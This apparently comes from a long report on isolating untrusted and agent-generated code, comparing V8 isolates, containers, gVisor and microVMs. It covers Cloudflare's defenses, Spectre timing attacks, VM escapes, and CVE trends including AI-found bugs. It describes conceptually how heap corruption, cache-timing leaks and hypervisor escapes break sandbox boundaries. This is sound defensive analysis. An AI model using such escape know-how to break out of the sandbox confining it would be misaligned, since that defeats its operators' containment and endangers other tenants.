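Varda argued that the large number of reported V8 bugs is partly good news. Google's automated tests had found almost all the bugs he saw, and Google paid outsiders $15,000 or more for a working escape. He would trust a product with no reported bugs less, because probably nobody has looked for them. His argument is a fair warning against judging security by the number of bug reports, but it doesn't show that V8 has fewer undiscovered bugs than a small hypervisor. A new bug can also expose far more tenants when they share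 a process. Cloudflare has added several defenses on the assumption that V8 will fail.

### Confining a corrupted heap to 4 GiB

The first of these is a V8 feature confusingly named the "V8 sandbox". It is a region of addresses inside a process, meant to keep damage in a script's heap from spreading to the rest of the process. *The V8 Sandbox* (2026), a conference talk, describes this as a shift from making the compiler correct to containing the effects of compiler bugs.

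Most attacks on V8 work by changing a pointer, which is the stored memory address of an object. An ordinary pointer has 64 bits and can refer to any address in the process. Since 2020, V8 has been able to save memory by storing 32-bit offsets instead. If the heap starts at address *B* and an object has the offset *d*, V8 finds the object at *B* + *d*. Because *d* has only 32 bits, *B* + *d* always falls within 4 GiB (2³² bytes) of *B*. An attacker who overwrites *d* can make it refer to the wrong object, but only to one inside the same 4 GiB.

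In *Safe in the sandbox* (September 2025), Corry and Gupta explain how Cloudflare uses this. Each V8 sandbox has 4 GiB for the heap and another 4 GiB for buffers, the blocks of raw data that scripts read and write. References to buffers have 33 bits, and 2³³ bytes is 8 GiB, so they cannot leave the sandbox either. When a script needs something stored elsewhere in the process, V8 keeps the address in a table outside the sandbox and stores only the position in that table in the heap. The kernel protects open files in much the same way, by giving a program a number instead of the kernel's own record of the file. The V8 team measured a slowdown of about 1% or less on typical workloads.

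V8 originally put every isolate in a process into one sandbox. This is fine for Chrome but was a problem for Cloudflare, which runs many tenants in one process. All the heaps had to share 4 GiB, or about 4 MiB each for 1,000 tenants. A corrupted offset could also reach another tenant's objects, because they were in the same 4 GiB. Cloudflare hired Igalia, a software consultancy, to add isolate groups, each with its own sandbox, and now puts one isolate in each group.

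Address space limits how many sandboxes fit in one process. A Linux process on most current servers has 128 TiB (131,072 GiB) of addresses, enough for at most 131,072 ÷ 8 = 16,384 sandboxes of 8 GiB each. Most of each 8 GiB is only reserved and uses no physical memory. Chrome reserves 1 TiB (1,024 GiB) for its sandbox, and only 128 sandboxes of that size would fit.

In practice, a process can hold fewer than 16,384 sandboxes, because it needs addresses for other things and each sandbox has to start at a multiple of 4 GiB. A program cannot ask Linux for that alignment directly, so V8 used to request 12 GiB, keep a suitable 8 GiB within it and give back the rest. Over time this left 8 GiB gaps, large enough for a sandbox but too small for the next 12 GiB request. Cloudflare changed V8 to reserve very large areas and pack the sandboxes inside them without gaps. Newer processors support a much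 larger address space, but not all of Cloudflare's servers have them.

Google tests a different arrangement from the one Cloudflare uses. In *Isolate groups without pointer compression?*, ClearScript Developers (2025) asked V8's mailing list why closing one isolate had triggered activity in another. Corry traced this to a memory pool the isolates shared and suggested a fix, and Michael Lippautz of the V8 team soon added a way to turn off the sharing when an isolate closes. The problem was unwanted activity, not leaked data. Lippautz also wrote that V8 officially supported only a single isolate group, that its compilers used a process-wide dispatcher, and that WebAssembly probably had shared parts too. Google's extensive testing is one of the main arguments for trusting V8, but it applies less directly to a configuration Google doesn't officially support.

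### Twelve keys

According to the readme in V8's source code, the V8 sandbox is meant only to prevent harmful writes to memory outside it. Its threat model assumes that an attacker can already read that memory, for example through timing, so the sandbox isn't meant to keep data secret. That may be acceptable in a browser process devoted to one site, but in a Workers process the memory outside the sandbox belongs to other customers.

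Cloudflare uses memory protection keys, a processor feature, to make such reads fail. The kernel labels each page of memory with a small number, called a key, and each thread has a register that lists the keys it may currently use. If a thread touches a page whose key isn't listed, the processor raises a fault, even though the page belongs to the same process. Modern x86 processors have about 15 usable keys. V8 uses a few for other purposes, which leaves Cloudflare about 12.

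Cloudflare first gave each isolate one of 12 keys at random to protect its heap. Two isolates have a 1 in 12 chance of sharing a key, so the processor blocks about 92% of attempts to read from one isolate into another. When it blocks a read, the runtime kills the script and alerts Cloudflare's engineers. An attacker who kept trying would need 12 attempts on average to succeed, and each failed attempt would raise an alarm.

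Corry and Gupta found a way to stop every attempt at one common kind of attack. A list in the heap stores its length, and an attacker who can corrupt the heap can change that length so that V8 accepts a huge index. The index has at most 32 bits, and the largest items in such a list take 8 bytes, so the access can land up to 2³² × 8 bytes, or 32 GiB, outside the sandbox. V8 normally surrounds a sandbox with 32 GiB of empty addresses on each side, where any access causes a fault. Even if neighboring sandboxes shared these empty areas, each sandbox would take up 40 GiB, and only 3,276 would fit in a process.

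Cloudflare uses the neighboring sandboxes in place of the empty areas. It packs the sandboxes side by side and assigns the keys in rotation, so sandbox 1 gets key 1, sandbox 12 gets key 12, and sandbox 13 gets key 1 again. Two sandboxes with the same key always have at least 11 others between them, which take up 11 × 8 = 88 GiB. A corrupted index reaches only 32 GiB, so it can reach only the four nearest sandboxes on either side, and none of those eight has the same key as the sandbox it started from. With random keys, about half of all sandboxes would share a key with at least one neighbor within reach.

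These calculations assume that the attacker can corrupt data inside the sandbox but cannot run arbitrary machine code. An ordinary program can change the register that controls the keys, so an attacker who could run any instruction could give themselves access to all 12 keys.

Rotation is also designed to stop an attacker with limited reach. An attacker who could read any address in the process would know that the next sandbox with the same key starts exactly 96 GiB away, whereas with random keys they would have to guess. Strict rotation therefore protects completely against a more common attack but less well against a more powerful one. That seems worthwhile, because attacks on V8 usually start by corrupting the heap, and the attacker then needs a separate flaw to get out of the V8 sandbox.

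Google's engineers considered protection keys for Chrome but doubted that they would be fast enough. *V8 Sandbox* (saelo, 2024), a design note on hardware support, points out that changing a thread's permissions can take more than 100 processor cycles, and Chrome would have to do it every time JavaScript called one of the browser's own functions. Cloudflare should need to do it mainly when a thread moves from one isolate to another. At 10,000 such moves a second and 100 cycles each, this would use about 0.03% of a 3 GHz core.

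### The process around the isolates

An attacker who manages to run machine code controls the whole Workers process. Cloudflare restricts that process with namespaces and seccomp, the Linux features that also confine containers, but applies them much more tightly. A container has to open files to start its program. The Workers runtime applies the restrictions after it has loaded but before it accepts any customer's code. By then it needs no files, so it runs with an empty file system and blocks every system call that deals with files. It also has no direct network access and can communicate only with certain other processes on the same machine.

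A supervisor process outside the runtime holds the customers' code and settings. When a request arrives for a Worker that isn't loaded yet, it includes the encryption key for that Worker's code. The runtime must give the supervisor this key to get the code, so an attacker inside the runtime cannot list the other Workers on the machine or ask for them. A separate process handles encrypted connections to visitors and never passes on the private keys for customers' websites.

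This outer sandbox protects the machine and tenants in other processes, but not tenants who share a process with the attacker. Cloudflare limits that group by running several copies of the runtime, called cordons, on each machine and assigning customers to them by how much it trusts them. For example, a customer on the free plan never shares a process with an enterprise customer, so an attacker with a new free account can reach at most other free accounts unless they also break out of the process.

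Cloudflare gives a Worker its own process when a developer attaches a debugger, because V8's debugging interface has received less security testing than the rest of the engine. It does the same for Workers whose behavior suggests an attempt to read secrets through timing. Varda and colleagues add that Cloudflare scans code for suspicious patterns, then blocks it or puts it behind further layers of protection.

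Rapid patching deals with bugs that somebody has already reported. V8 is open source, so attackers can study a fix to find the bug as soon as Google publishes it. Cloudflare's *Mitigating Spectre and Other Security Threats* (2020) reported that the company installed V8 fixes in under 24 hours, while Chrome had recently reduced its delay from 33 days to 15. Cloudflare builds the new version automatically, and a person approves it with one click. By 2026, Varda and colleagues described Cloudflare's delay as a matter of hours. Patching quickly doesn't help against bugs that only an attacker knows about, so Cloudflare relies on its other layers for those.

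Cloudflare also has a good chance of noticing an attack. Failed attempts to corrupt memory often crash the process, and Varda said in 2019 that such crashes were rare enough for engineers to investigate every one. They could also see which script was running. Cloudflare kept a copy of all the code on its platform and didn't let scripts create new code as they ran, so an attacker who used a secret bug was likely to reveal it to Cloudflare. Dynamic Workers change this, because the code arrives only when it is about to run. To keep the same record, Cloudflare would have to store all the code that agents generate.

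### Isolates without Cloudflare's other layers

Developers who run isolates on their own servers don't get all of these defenses. Cloudflare publishes its runtime as workerd, and the workerd README warns that it "is not a hardened sandbox". Anyone who uses workerd to run possibly malicious code has to put it inside a secure sandbox, such as a virtual machine.

Another option is isolated-vm, a package that creates isolates inside a Node.js program. Endor Labs, a software security company, reports that developers download it more than a million times a week. Mastra, a toolkit for building agents, uses it to run model-written code that calls tools. An attacker who escapes V8 in such a program gains access to whatever the surrounding process can reach, which may include the harness and its credentials.

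An operator with many customers can sensibly give each customer a microVM and run that customer's snippets as isolates inside it. A V8 bug then exposes only one customer's data, and every snippet after the first still starts in milliseconds. But each customer needs a guest kernel and a separate copy of the engine, so the operator loses much of the saving that led Cloudflare to choose isolates.

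## Timing leaks between neighbours on the same hardware

A hostile tenant can sometimes read a neighbor's data even when V8, the kernel and the hypervisor all work as intended. The leak comes from shortcuts that modern processors take to save time, and the attacker recovers the data by measuring how long certain operations take. An agent won't do this by accident, so the danger is mainly for services that run many customers' code on one machine.

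### How a wrong guess leaves a trace

Reading from main memory is slow, so a processor keeps copies of recently used data in a cache, a small and much faster memory. When a program has to choose between two paths and the data for the choice hasn't arrived yet, the processor's branch predictor guesses the outcome from earlier ones. The processor then starts running the guessed path, which is called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the other path.

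The cache stays changed after the processor discards the results. Suppose a script asks for item 5,000 of a ten-item list. V8's check will refuse the request, but if similar requests have nearly always passed, the processor may guess that this one will too and briefly read whatever is stored at that position. The script never receives the value, but if the processor also used it to choose which of two other places in memory to read next, the chosen place is now in the cache. A later read from that place will be a few nanoseconds faster, and the difference reveals one bit of the value.

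Researchers disclosed these attacks, known as Spectre, in 2018. Isolates are especially exposed because tenants share a process, so the attacker's own code can try to read the addresses of other tenants' data when the processor guesses wrong. With separate processes, the attacker's page table normally doesn't include addresses for another process's data, so the attacker has to influence the guesses the processor makes while running someone else's program or the kernel.

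### Cloudflare's attempt to slow attacks down

The V8 team has said that V8 cannot defend against Spectre by itself, and Chrome relies on separate processes instead. Cloudflare considered a process per tenant too expensive, so it tried to stop Workers from measuring time. Cloudflare explained in 2020 that a Worker's clock does not advance while its code runs. Workers can't use several threads, because one thread could count steps and serve as a clock for another. Customers also can't upload machine code, which would give them access to the processor's own timer.

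These measures don't stop another computer from timing a Worker's responses. The measurements are noisy, but an attacker can average many of them. Cloudflare argued that a slow enough attack is harmless, and that new Spectre attacks tended to be slower than old ones. It also restarted the whole runtime every day, which moved everything in memory and forced an attacker to start searching again.

In *Dynamic Process Isolation*, Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues (2021) worked with Cloudflare to test these defenses and estimated that an attack could leak 120 bits an hour, or a 256-bit key in a little over two hours. This was a best case because the outside clock ran on the same machine as the attacking code, and the calculation assumed that every attempt succeeded, although the best version fetched the target data only 54% of the time. Each run also took about 30 seconds, while Workers then had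 a default limit of 50 milliseconds of processor time, so the attack couldn't have worked under the default settings. However, Cloudflare was considering longer limits, and Schwarzl and colleagues warned that slow demonstrations often need only more engineering to become practical.

The study's proposed defense, Dynamic Process Isolation, uses the processor's counts of events such as branches, the points where a program chooses a path. An attack spends most of its time in a small piece of code with many branches, so if a Worker executes unusually many branches for the amount of code it uses, the runtime moves it to its own process. There, the operating system's Spectre defenses protect the other tenants. A wrongly suspected Worker keeps running, but less efficiently. In production, the detector wrongly flagged 0.61% of Workers, and monitoring slowed the system by about 2%.

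In a test with typical light Workers, giving every tenant its own process took eight times as much processor time and two to five times as much memory. For one unusually demanding Worker, it took only about 60% more processor time and 20 to 70% more memory. An agent's 50-millisecond snippet is probably closer to the demanding Worker, because typical Workers finish in under a millisecond and so spend a larger share of their time switching between processes. A process per snippet may therefore be more affordable for an agent service than it was for Cloudflare.

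### Twelve bits a second

In the 2021 study, researchers concluded that Dynamic Process Isolation fully prevented Spectre attacks between tenants. In 2024 and early 2025, Cloudflare engineers and University of Edinburgh researchers tried again, this time on the live service. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report leaking up to 12 bits a second, 360 times the earlier rate, with 99.16% accuracy. They attacked only Workers they controlled, and read a login token they had placed in one of them.

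At 12 bits a second, reading 256 bits takes about 21 seconds, not counting the time to set up the measurement and find the secret in memory. On average, about two of the bits would be wrong, so an attacker would have to read some of them again. The researchers chose favorable conditions, working at night on a machine using 10 to 25% of its processor capacity. More traffic slowed the attack but didn't stop it. In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Schwarzl and Pedersen call it "quite trivial" to get the attacking Worker into the same process as its victim.

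The 2021 attack relied on simple repetition, while the new one magnified a single difference in the cache until even an imprecise outside clock could detect it. Cloudflare had expected attacks to keep getting slower, but this proved wrong on its own platform.

Dynamic Process Isolation missed the attack for two reasons. It moved a suspicious Worker only after the current execution had finished, and a long-lived connection could keep one execution going for hours. Constantly exchanging messages with the outside clock also made the Worker run a lot of ordinary networking code, so its branches no longer looked unusually frequent. Schwarzl and colleagues regard this as a basic weakness of the method, since attackers control their own network traffic.

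Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness over the previous three years, but this is only moderately reassuring because the detector had missed the researchers' attack.

### What the repairs fix

Cloudflare has since added the V8 sandbox and memory protection keys, and improved its detector. The attack relied on one of the few JavaScript object types that still stored a full 64-bit address. The V8 sandbox replaces that address with an offset, and the researchers confirmed in a local test that their method then fails. But V8 has not yet converted every object type, and other forms of Spectre may not need an object that stores a full address.

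The protection keys that Corry and Gupta describe now block most reads from one isolate's heap into another's, but not reads between isolates that share a key. In 2021, Schwarzl and colleagues dismissed protection keys as impractical for Workers because there are too few to separate thousands of tenants. There are still too few, but they make an attack much harder even though some tenants share a key.

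The improved detector accounts for Workers that run for a long time or exchange many messages. Cloudflare is also investigating whether it could detect an attack from the timing of those messages. Cloudflare cannot remove the outside clock as long as Workers are allowed to contact other computers.

For agents, a developer can largely remove this outside source of timing by blocking a Dynamic Worker's network access. The code might still be able to measure time roughly from the harness's replies. But an attack should be much harder from a snippet with no network access and a short time limit than from the long-running Workers in the study.

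Developers could also keep passwords and tokens out of the shared process. Schwarzl and colleagues discuss a design called LeakLess, in which a separate module adds secrets to outgoing requests. Developers have to mark which data is secret, and the design doesn't help when the Worker itself has to process that data.

### Leaks between processes

A separate process removes the easiest form of Spectre, in which the attacker's own code reads a neighbour's memory directly. But processes and ordinary containers still call the same kernel, which has access to every tenant's data.

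In 2026, two researchers at MIT found new ways past the Spectre defenses of Intel and AMD processors, as Bada (2026) describes in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*. They used the few nanoseconds between when a processor cleans up its predictions and when it uses them, and read Linux's password file in 18 minutes. AMD is fixing the problem, while Intel chose to pay the researchers a bounty instead.

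In September, the research group VUSec disclosed Branch Target Reuse, which affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors. It targets compilers that produce machine code while a program runs, according to Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*. Browsers, language runtimes and the kernel all contain such compilers. Underhill (2026), in *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes*, reports that an attacker can use the kernel's compiler to obtain a hash of the administrator's password. V8 also contains such compilers, so operators of isolates have reason to follow this work.

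A virtual machine doesn't protect the processes inside it from each other. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) describes three flaws that could expose data between processes in the same virtual machine. Customers had to update the guest operating system, then stop and restart the virtual machine. An operator who runs the harness and generated code in one virtual machine depends on such updates to protect the harness's keys.

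### Leaks between virtual machines

In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich presented VMScape, an attack that lets a guest read the memory of its own virtual machine monitor. Semiconductor Engineering reported that it read 32 bytes a second from QEMU on an AMD Zen 4 processor. According to SecurityWeek, finding and reading a secret key took 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes).

jcjgraf, who co-wrote the VMScape paper, explained in an online comment that Linux already cleared the branch predictor when it switched between two guests or two processes, but not when it switched between a guest and its monitor, such as QEMU or Firecracker, because those run in the same process. jcjgraf also stressed that VMScape does not read one virtual machine's data from another. If each guest has its own monitor, the attacker mostly gets data that the host holds for the attacker's own virtual machine, such as the key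 to an encrypted disk.

The fix is to clear the branch predictor before the monitor runs. Linux skips this step when KVM handles an exit by itself, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE*. The overhead is usually about 1%, according to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*. The kernel developers warn of higher overhead for workloads that often switch to the monitor, in a description reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2025-40300*. A package install that writes thousands of small files to a virtual disk could be one such workload.

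In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues describe a more serious attack. They rented ordinary virtual machines from Google Cloud and stole the private key of a web server in a neighbouring virtual machine. They had Google's permission and used physical machines that ran only their own virtual machines. The attack succeeded in 25 of 28 runs and took 14.2 hours on average. It also succeeded in all ten runs on a machine deliberately kept busy, and neither Google's nor Amazon's monitoring detected the researchers' activity.

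The attack used L1 Terminal Fault, a 2018 flaw in older Intel processors that lets a guest read data from the innermost cache of the core it is running on. Cloud providers had responded by emptying that cache at certain moments and by keeping guests that don't trust each other off the same core. But the host's kernel still ran on the attacker's core. The researchers found code in KVM that they could use to bring another guest's data into that core's cache during a wrong guess by the processor, even if the other guest was running on a different core.

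The attack read about one byte (8 bits) a second, not much slower than the attack on Workers. On Google's machines, about half of those bytes were wrong and had to be read again. Most of the 14 hours went into finding the data, a search that the extra boundary made much longer. Reading the key took less than half an hour.

On Amazon's cloud, the same attack reached only harmless host data. Amazon keeps guests' memory out of the host kernel's page table, so the kernel cannot load it even by mistake. Hertogh and colleagues judge that this approach has little effect on performance. Google has since deployed a similar protection on the affected machines and paid the team more than $150,000. Linux has removed the KVM code that made the attack possible.

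### What an attacker has to share with the victim

The attacks differ in what the attacker and the victim's data must have in common:

| What they share | Boundaries affected | What can leak | Main defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A process | V8 isolates | Another tenant's memory | Protection keys, the V8 sandbox, separate processes |
| A kernel with access to both tenants' memory | Processes, containers, gVisor, some virtual machines | Memory of the host or another tenant | Clearing the predictor, keeping guest memory out of the kernel's page table |
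| A processor core | All | Data still in the innermost cache | Emptying the cache, not sharing cores |
| Only an outer cache | All | Which memory a neighbor uses, but not its contents | Separate machines, careful cryptographic code |

Keeping tenants on separate cores therefore solves only part of the problem. It does little to protect isolates, because the attacker's code can load a neighbour's data into its own core's cache. It also didn't stop the attack on Google Cloud, where the host's kernel loaded the data into the cache of the attacker's core.

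The reason to give tenants separate cores is that some processor flaws expose whatever data passes through a core. Researchers reported more of these flaws in Intel processors in 2019 and 2023 and in AMD processors in 2025. In November 2026, *SKYFALL* showed that the fixes for the AMD flaw were incomplete. The attack requires privileged access to the machine, so it mainly threatens customers who use confidential virtual machines to protect data from the cloud's own administrators. An operator who never lets two tenants share a core has some protection against flaws that nobody has reported yet.

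To keep tenants apart, the host has to stop them from sharing a core at the same time and also empty the cache between them. Many cores run two threads at once, so emptying the cache between tenants doesn't help if another tenant is on the second thread. If tenants take turns on a core and nothing empties the cache, one tenant's data may still be there when the next arrives. Doing both keeps guests apart on processors with the 2018 flaw, but a guest can still read some of the host's data. To prevent that, the host would have to empty the cache every time a guest resumes, and either leave the second thread idle whenever the kernel runs or turn off second threads altogether. Hertogh and colleagues say that both thread measures greatly reduce performance.

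A research design called Quarantine goes further and runs the host's kernel and the guests on different cores. The published results don't cover its performance with more than one virtual machine, so it's unclear whether a service with thousands of agents could afford to run it.

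## Security flaws found in each kind of boundary

Many timing attacks leak only a few bits a second, but an ordinary programming mistake in the code that enforces a boundary can give an attacker far more. Most published sandbox escapes start with such a mistake. Vendors and researchers record these mistakes in the CVE list, a public catalog of security flaws. The number of entries for each boundary depends heavily on who is looking for flaws and what they choose to record, so comparing boundaries by these totals can mislead.

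### What the totals include

The Linux kernel had 2,308 new CVEs in the first half of 2026, more than any other vendor or project, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That's a Good Thing* (2026). Google came second with 1,752. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a longtime kernel maintainer, posted the figures and argued that they reflect responsible reporting rather than poor security.

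The Linux kernel project has assigned its own CVE entries since February 2024. It errs heavily on the side of caution because almost any bug in a running kernel might help an attacker, so an entry doesn't mean that anyone has found a way to exploit the bug. noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days* describes a burst of entries that came from a review backlog, built up during six weeks of conferences and vacations, but looked like a wave of new flaws.

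Openwall (2026) published an attempt to identify urgent kernel CVEs, in which a series of Claude models screened 481 CVEs and set aside 214 (44%) without reading the code changes. Sandbox operators can probably ignore more, since many kernel bugs are in drivers for hardware that servers don't have.

Chrome's totals are also large. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), a notice that comes with new versions of the browser, listed 370 security fixes for Chrome 151 in July, 327 for Chrome 152 in August and 230 for Chrome 153 in September. *Google's new two-week release era begins with Chrome 153* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that Google had just started to release versions every two weeks, so the September figure covers a shorter period and the drop may not be an improvement. By December 1, a single update had 229 fixes, 21 of them critical, according to *21 critical vulnerabilities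 in the latest Chrome update* (Arntz, 2026).

At least five of the September fixes were in V8, but many others were in graphics code, which a server running isolates doesn't need.

gVisor, Firecracker and the container launcher runc have far fewer entries. They are also much smaller than Linux or Chrome, and fewer people search them for bugs, so the low counts are not proof of safety.

### Kernel bugs and containers

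The Fragnesia flaw, published in May 2026, shows how an ordinary kernel bug can defeat a process sandbox or a container. Intruder's *CVE-2026-46300* (2026) describes a logic error in the kernel's networking code. The kernel could lose the marker showing that part of a packet's data belonged to a file, and then overwrite the copy of that file in memory. An unprivileged process could use this to alter a read-only program such as `su` and become root. The fix preserves the marker.

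Containers that start from the same image can share the kernel's copy of that image's files, so a change made from one container might also affect the others. *Dirty Frag*, a comparison from May 2026, examined a related flaw of the same name in a container and in a Firecracker microVM. In the microVM, the attack damaged only the guest kernel's copy and did not reach the host, even though the attacking code started with more privileges than in the container.

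Researchers found SCTPhantom after it had been in the Linux kernel for 18 years (Antipov, 2026, *18 лет в ядре Linux*). The flaw lets an attacker gain root access and escape a container. It is in the kernel's support for SCTP, a network protocol that few agents need. A program in gVisor normally cannot open a socket in the host's kernel, so it should not be able to reach a bug like this.

In September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added three Linux kernel flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, according to *Organizations Warned of 3 Exploited Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). The flaws could let an attacker read or change memory, or crash the machine.

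In November 2025, the maintainers of runc, a container runtime, fixed three flaws in how it sets up a container's files. A malicious container could use them to write to sensitive files in `/proc` and take over the host. The fixed versions check more carefully what runc is about to mount. User namespaces, which rootless containers use, block the most serious effects.

gVisor has a much thinner record. One flaw from 2025 let a program read files that its user account shouldn't have been able to open, because the sandbox's first process kept root-like permissions for too long. This is a failure of the rules inside a sandbox, which is less serious than an escape to the host. It is still too little evidence to show that gVisor is safer than a virtual machine, given how many more researchers study Linux and KVM.

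### Escapes from virtual machines

*Dirty Frag* also stated that only one guest-to-host escape from KVM had ever been publicly demonstrated. Researchers soon published several more, along with a flaw in Firecracker:

| Flaw | Faulty code | What an attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Januscape | KVM on Intel and AMD | A guest on the machine | Escape to the host |
| ITScape | KVM on Arm | A monitor that creates one particular virtual device | Code running in the host's kernel |
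| Zapscape | KVM on Intel and AMD | Nested virtualization and high privileges in the guest | A file owned by root on the host |
| CVE-2026-5747 | Firecracker | Root in the guest | A crash of the monitor, or possibly code running on the host |
| PwnEscape | The host kernel's networking code | A guest that can send specially made packets | Memory leaked from a live service; host takeover in a lab |

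Januscape, a flaw that allows a guest to escape its virtual machine, had been in KVM for 16 years when Hyunwoo Kim disclosed it in July (*One Rented VM. Sixteen Years*, 2026). Google paid $250,000 for it (*Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*). Zapscape, another KVM flaw, is easier to avoid because a guest can reach it only where the operator has enabled nested virtualization (GajShield, *New Zapscape KVM flaw could let privileged L1 guest code escape*).

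ITScape is a race condition in KVM's emulation of an Arm interrupt controller, the part that tells a processor when a device needs attention. KVM emulates the controller inside the host's kernel, so it isn't one of Firecracker's five emulated devices. *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)* reports tests in which recent versions of Firecracker exposed the faulty controller, as did QEMU and Kata's Dragonball. The container runtime urunc did not, because its seccomp filter stopped the virtual machine monitor from creating that device. When the testers removed the filter, the flaw became reachable.

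A flaw in Firecracker let a guest write outside the memory intended for it, according to CraftedSignal. Firecracker's use of Rust didn't prevent it. If operators use both the jailer and Firecracker's seccomp filter, these should limit what an attacker can do next.

PwnEscape came from a public challenge by Vercel, a cloud company that runs each customer's code in a Firecracker microVM. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai could make each outgoing packet carry about 32 bytes of the host's memory, the length of a 256-bit key. Yibelo demonstrated the leak on Vercel's live service. On his own machines, he also crashed a host with two packets and took control of it.

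Vercel said nobody in the challenge had shown they could read a customer's files, secrets or application data, and there is no sign of a real attack. pwn.ai found no mistake in Vercel's setup, which it considered stricter than normal industry practice. The faulty code was in the host's kernel, which had to handle the guest's packets however carefully Firecracker had confined the guest. The fix checks in five places that a packet's checksum information cannot point into the wrong part of the packet. Its author describes it as "a defence in depth measure" rather than a complete solution.

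Most of the flaws in the table were in KVM or the host's network code, but Wilhelm (2021), of Google's Project Zero, wrote that the large majority of flaws then known in KVM-based systems affected QEMU and its devices. Firecracker lacks most of those devices. QEMU is still not safe, as Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes a new escape through its virtual graphics device.

### Eight exploited flaws in Chrome, four of them in V8

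Chrome provides unusually good evidence about V8 because Google announces when attackers are already using a flaw. Google had patched six such flaws in 2026 by September 3. *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (Markovic, 2026) reported a seventh on September 9, and *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026) reported an eighth in November.

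Four of the eight were in V8:

| Patched | Part of Chrome | Known time from report to patch |
|---|---|---|
| February | CSS, which controls page layout | – |
| March | Skia, a graphics library | – |
| March | V8 | – |
| April | Dawn, a graphics component | – |
| June | V8 | About six weeks |
| September 3 | V8 | – |
| September 8 | V8 | 33 days |
| November | XML | Four days or less |

*Chrome Zero-Day Vulnerability CVE-2026-5281 Fix Guide 2026 Edition* (2026) gives the locations of the first four flaws. Help Net Security's *Google fixes Chrome zero-day with in-the-wild exploit (CVE-2026-5281)* (2026) confirms that the April flaw was in Dawn. The June flaw let attackers read and write outside V8's intended memory. They combined it with a second flaw to break out of Chrome's sandbox, according to Daily Security Review's *Google Patches 5th Chrome Zero-Day* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Google Patches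 6th Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) reports that on September 3 Google fixed a type confusion flaw, in which V8 treats one kind of object as another.

V8 flaws like these are more dangerous where tenants share a process than in Chrome. But it is unclear how many of the four would have worked against Cloudflare's additional defenses, and Google has withheld the technical details of at least the three most recent V8 flaws.

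The four V8 flaws also can't be compared directly with the handful of KVM escapes. Chrome has more than a billion users, which makes it a valuable target, and Google watches for attacks on it, while a break-in on a cloud host may go unnoticed.

Severity ratings can't replace this kind of evidence. Google rated the V8 flaw of September 8 only "Medium", although attackers were using it.

### What Google pays for an escape

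Bug bounties roughly indicate how hard a boundary is to break, since a company shouldn't have to pay much for an exploit that many people can easily write. Google pays $250,000 for a full escape from a KVM guest. Its Linux kernel exploit contest offered up to $133,337 in 2022, and its V8 contest offered $10,000 for a working exploit when it opened in 2023.

This order matches the usual view that KVM is the hardest of the three to break and V8 the easiest, but the rewards don't measure how much harder one is than another. The KVM reward is for a complete escape to the host, while a V8 exploit may give an attacker control of only a restricted process. The rewards also depend on Google's budget and on how much it wants to attract researchers to a target.

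Rewards for individual flaws vary even more. Attackers used three V8 flaws for which Google paid very different amounts: $55,000 for the one it patched in June, $1,000 for the one it patched on September 3 and $2,500 for the one it patched five days later. Google generally pays more for a report that demonstrates a working attack, which probably explains much of the gap. An attacker who can turn a flaw into a working attack alone may therefore value it at far more than its reward.

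Rewards also change more slowly than the cost of finding a bug. Yibelo found PwnEscape with a system that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its main reasoning engine, while his team directed the work and tested the results. At Calif, Claude found the QEMU escape after only a few prompts from the researchers. If a model can do work that used to take a specialist months, a $250,000 reward is a less reliable guide to what an escape costs an attacker.

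### More bugs, found by AI

Security researchers recorded about 500 CVEs for each Linux release from 6.9 to 6.19, according to TechSpot (2026). The figure rose to about 1,000 for Linux 7.0 and more than 1,500 for 7.2, and could exceed 2,000 for 7.3. AI tools found most of the bugs in the recent releases. Kroah-Hartman expects "a very long 18 months at the least" before the kernel developers catch up, noze reports.

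AI now regularly helps find flaws in Chrome too. In October, Google fixed 353 flaws in Chrome 156. It credited an Anthropic researcher assisted by Claude with finding one critical flaw and OpenAI Codex Security with finding another. SecurityWeek reported that Google itself used AI to find most of the flaws in another recent batch.

The number of exploited Chrome flaws has not risen in the same way. Google patched eight in 2025 as well. The surge in discoveries therefore seems to be mostly old mistakes that nobody had noticed or exploited. Fixing them should make the software safer in the long run, as long as developers don't add new mistakes faster than they fix old ones.

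In the short run, defenders have many flaws to fix at once, and attackers can use similar tools. AI can also help attackers turn a published fix into an exploit. Daily Security Review says AI has already shortened the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks, but it gives no measurements.

Fixes for the Linux kernel have already lagged behind the discovery of flaws. In October, Anthropic reported that it had exploited a flaw in the kernel's network code to run commands as root. The flaw affected servers that use Multipath TCP, an extension that lets one connection use several network routes. *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux still lacked fixes. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six other Linux flaws became public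 later that month, one with a working root exploit and no merged fix.

### From a report to a patched machine

Developers have to write a patch, a vendor has to release it, and the operator has to install it on every machine. Published patch times often cover only part of this process.

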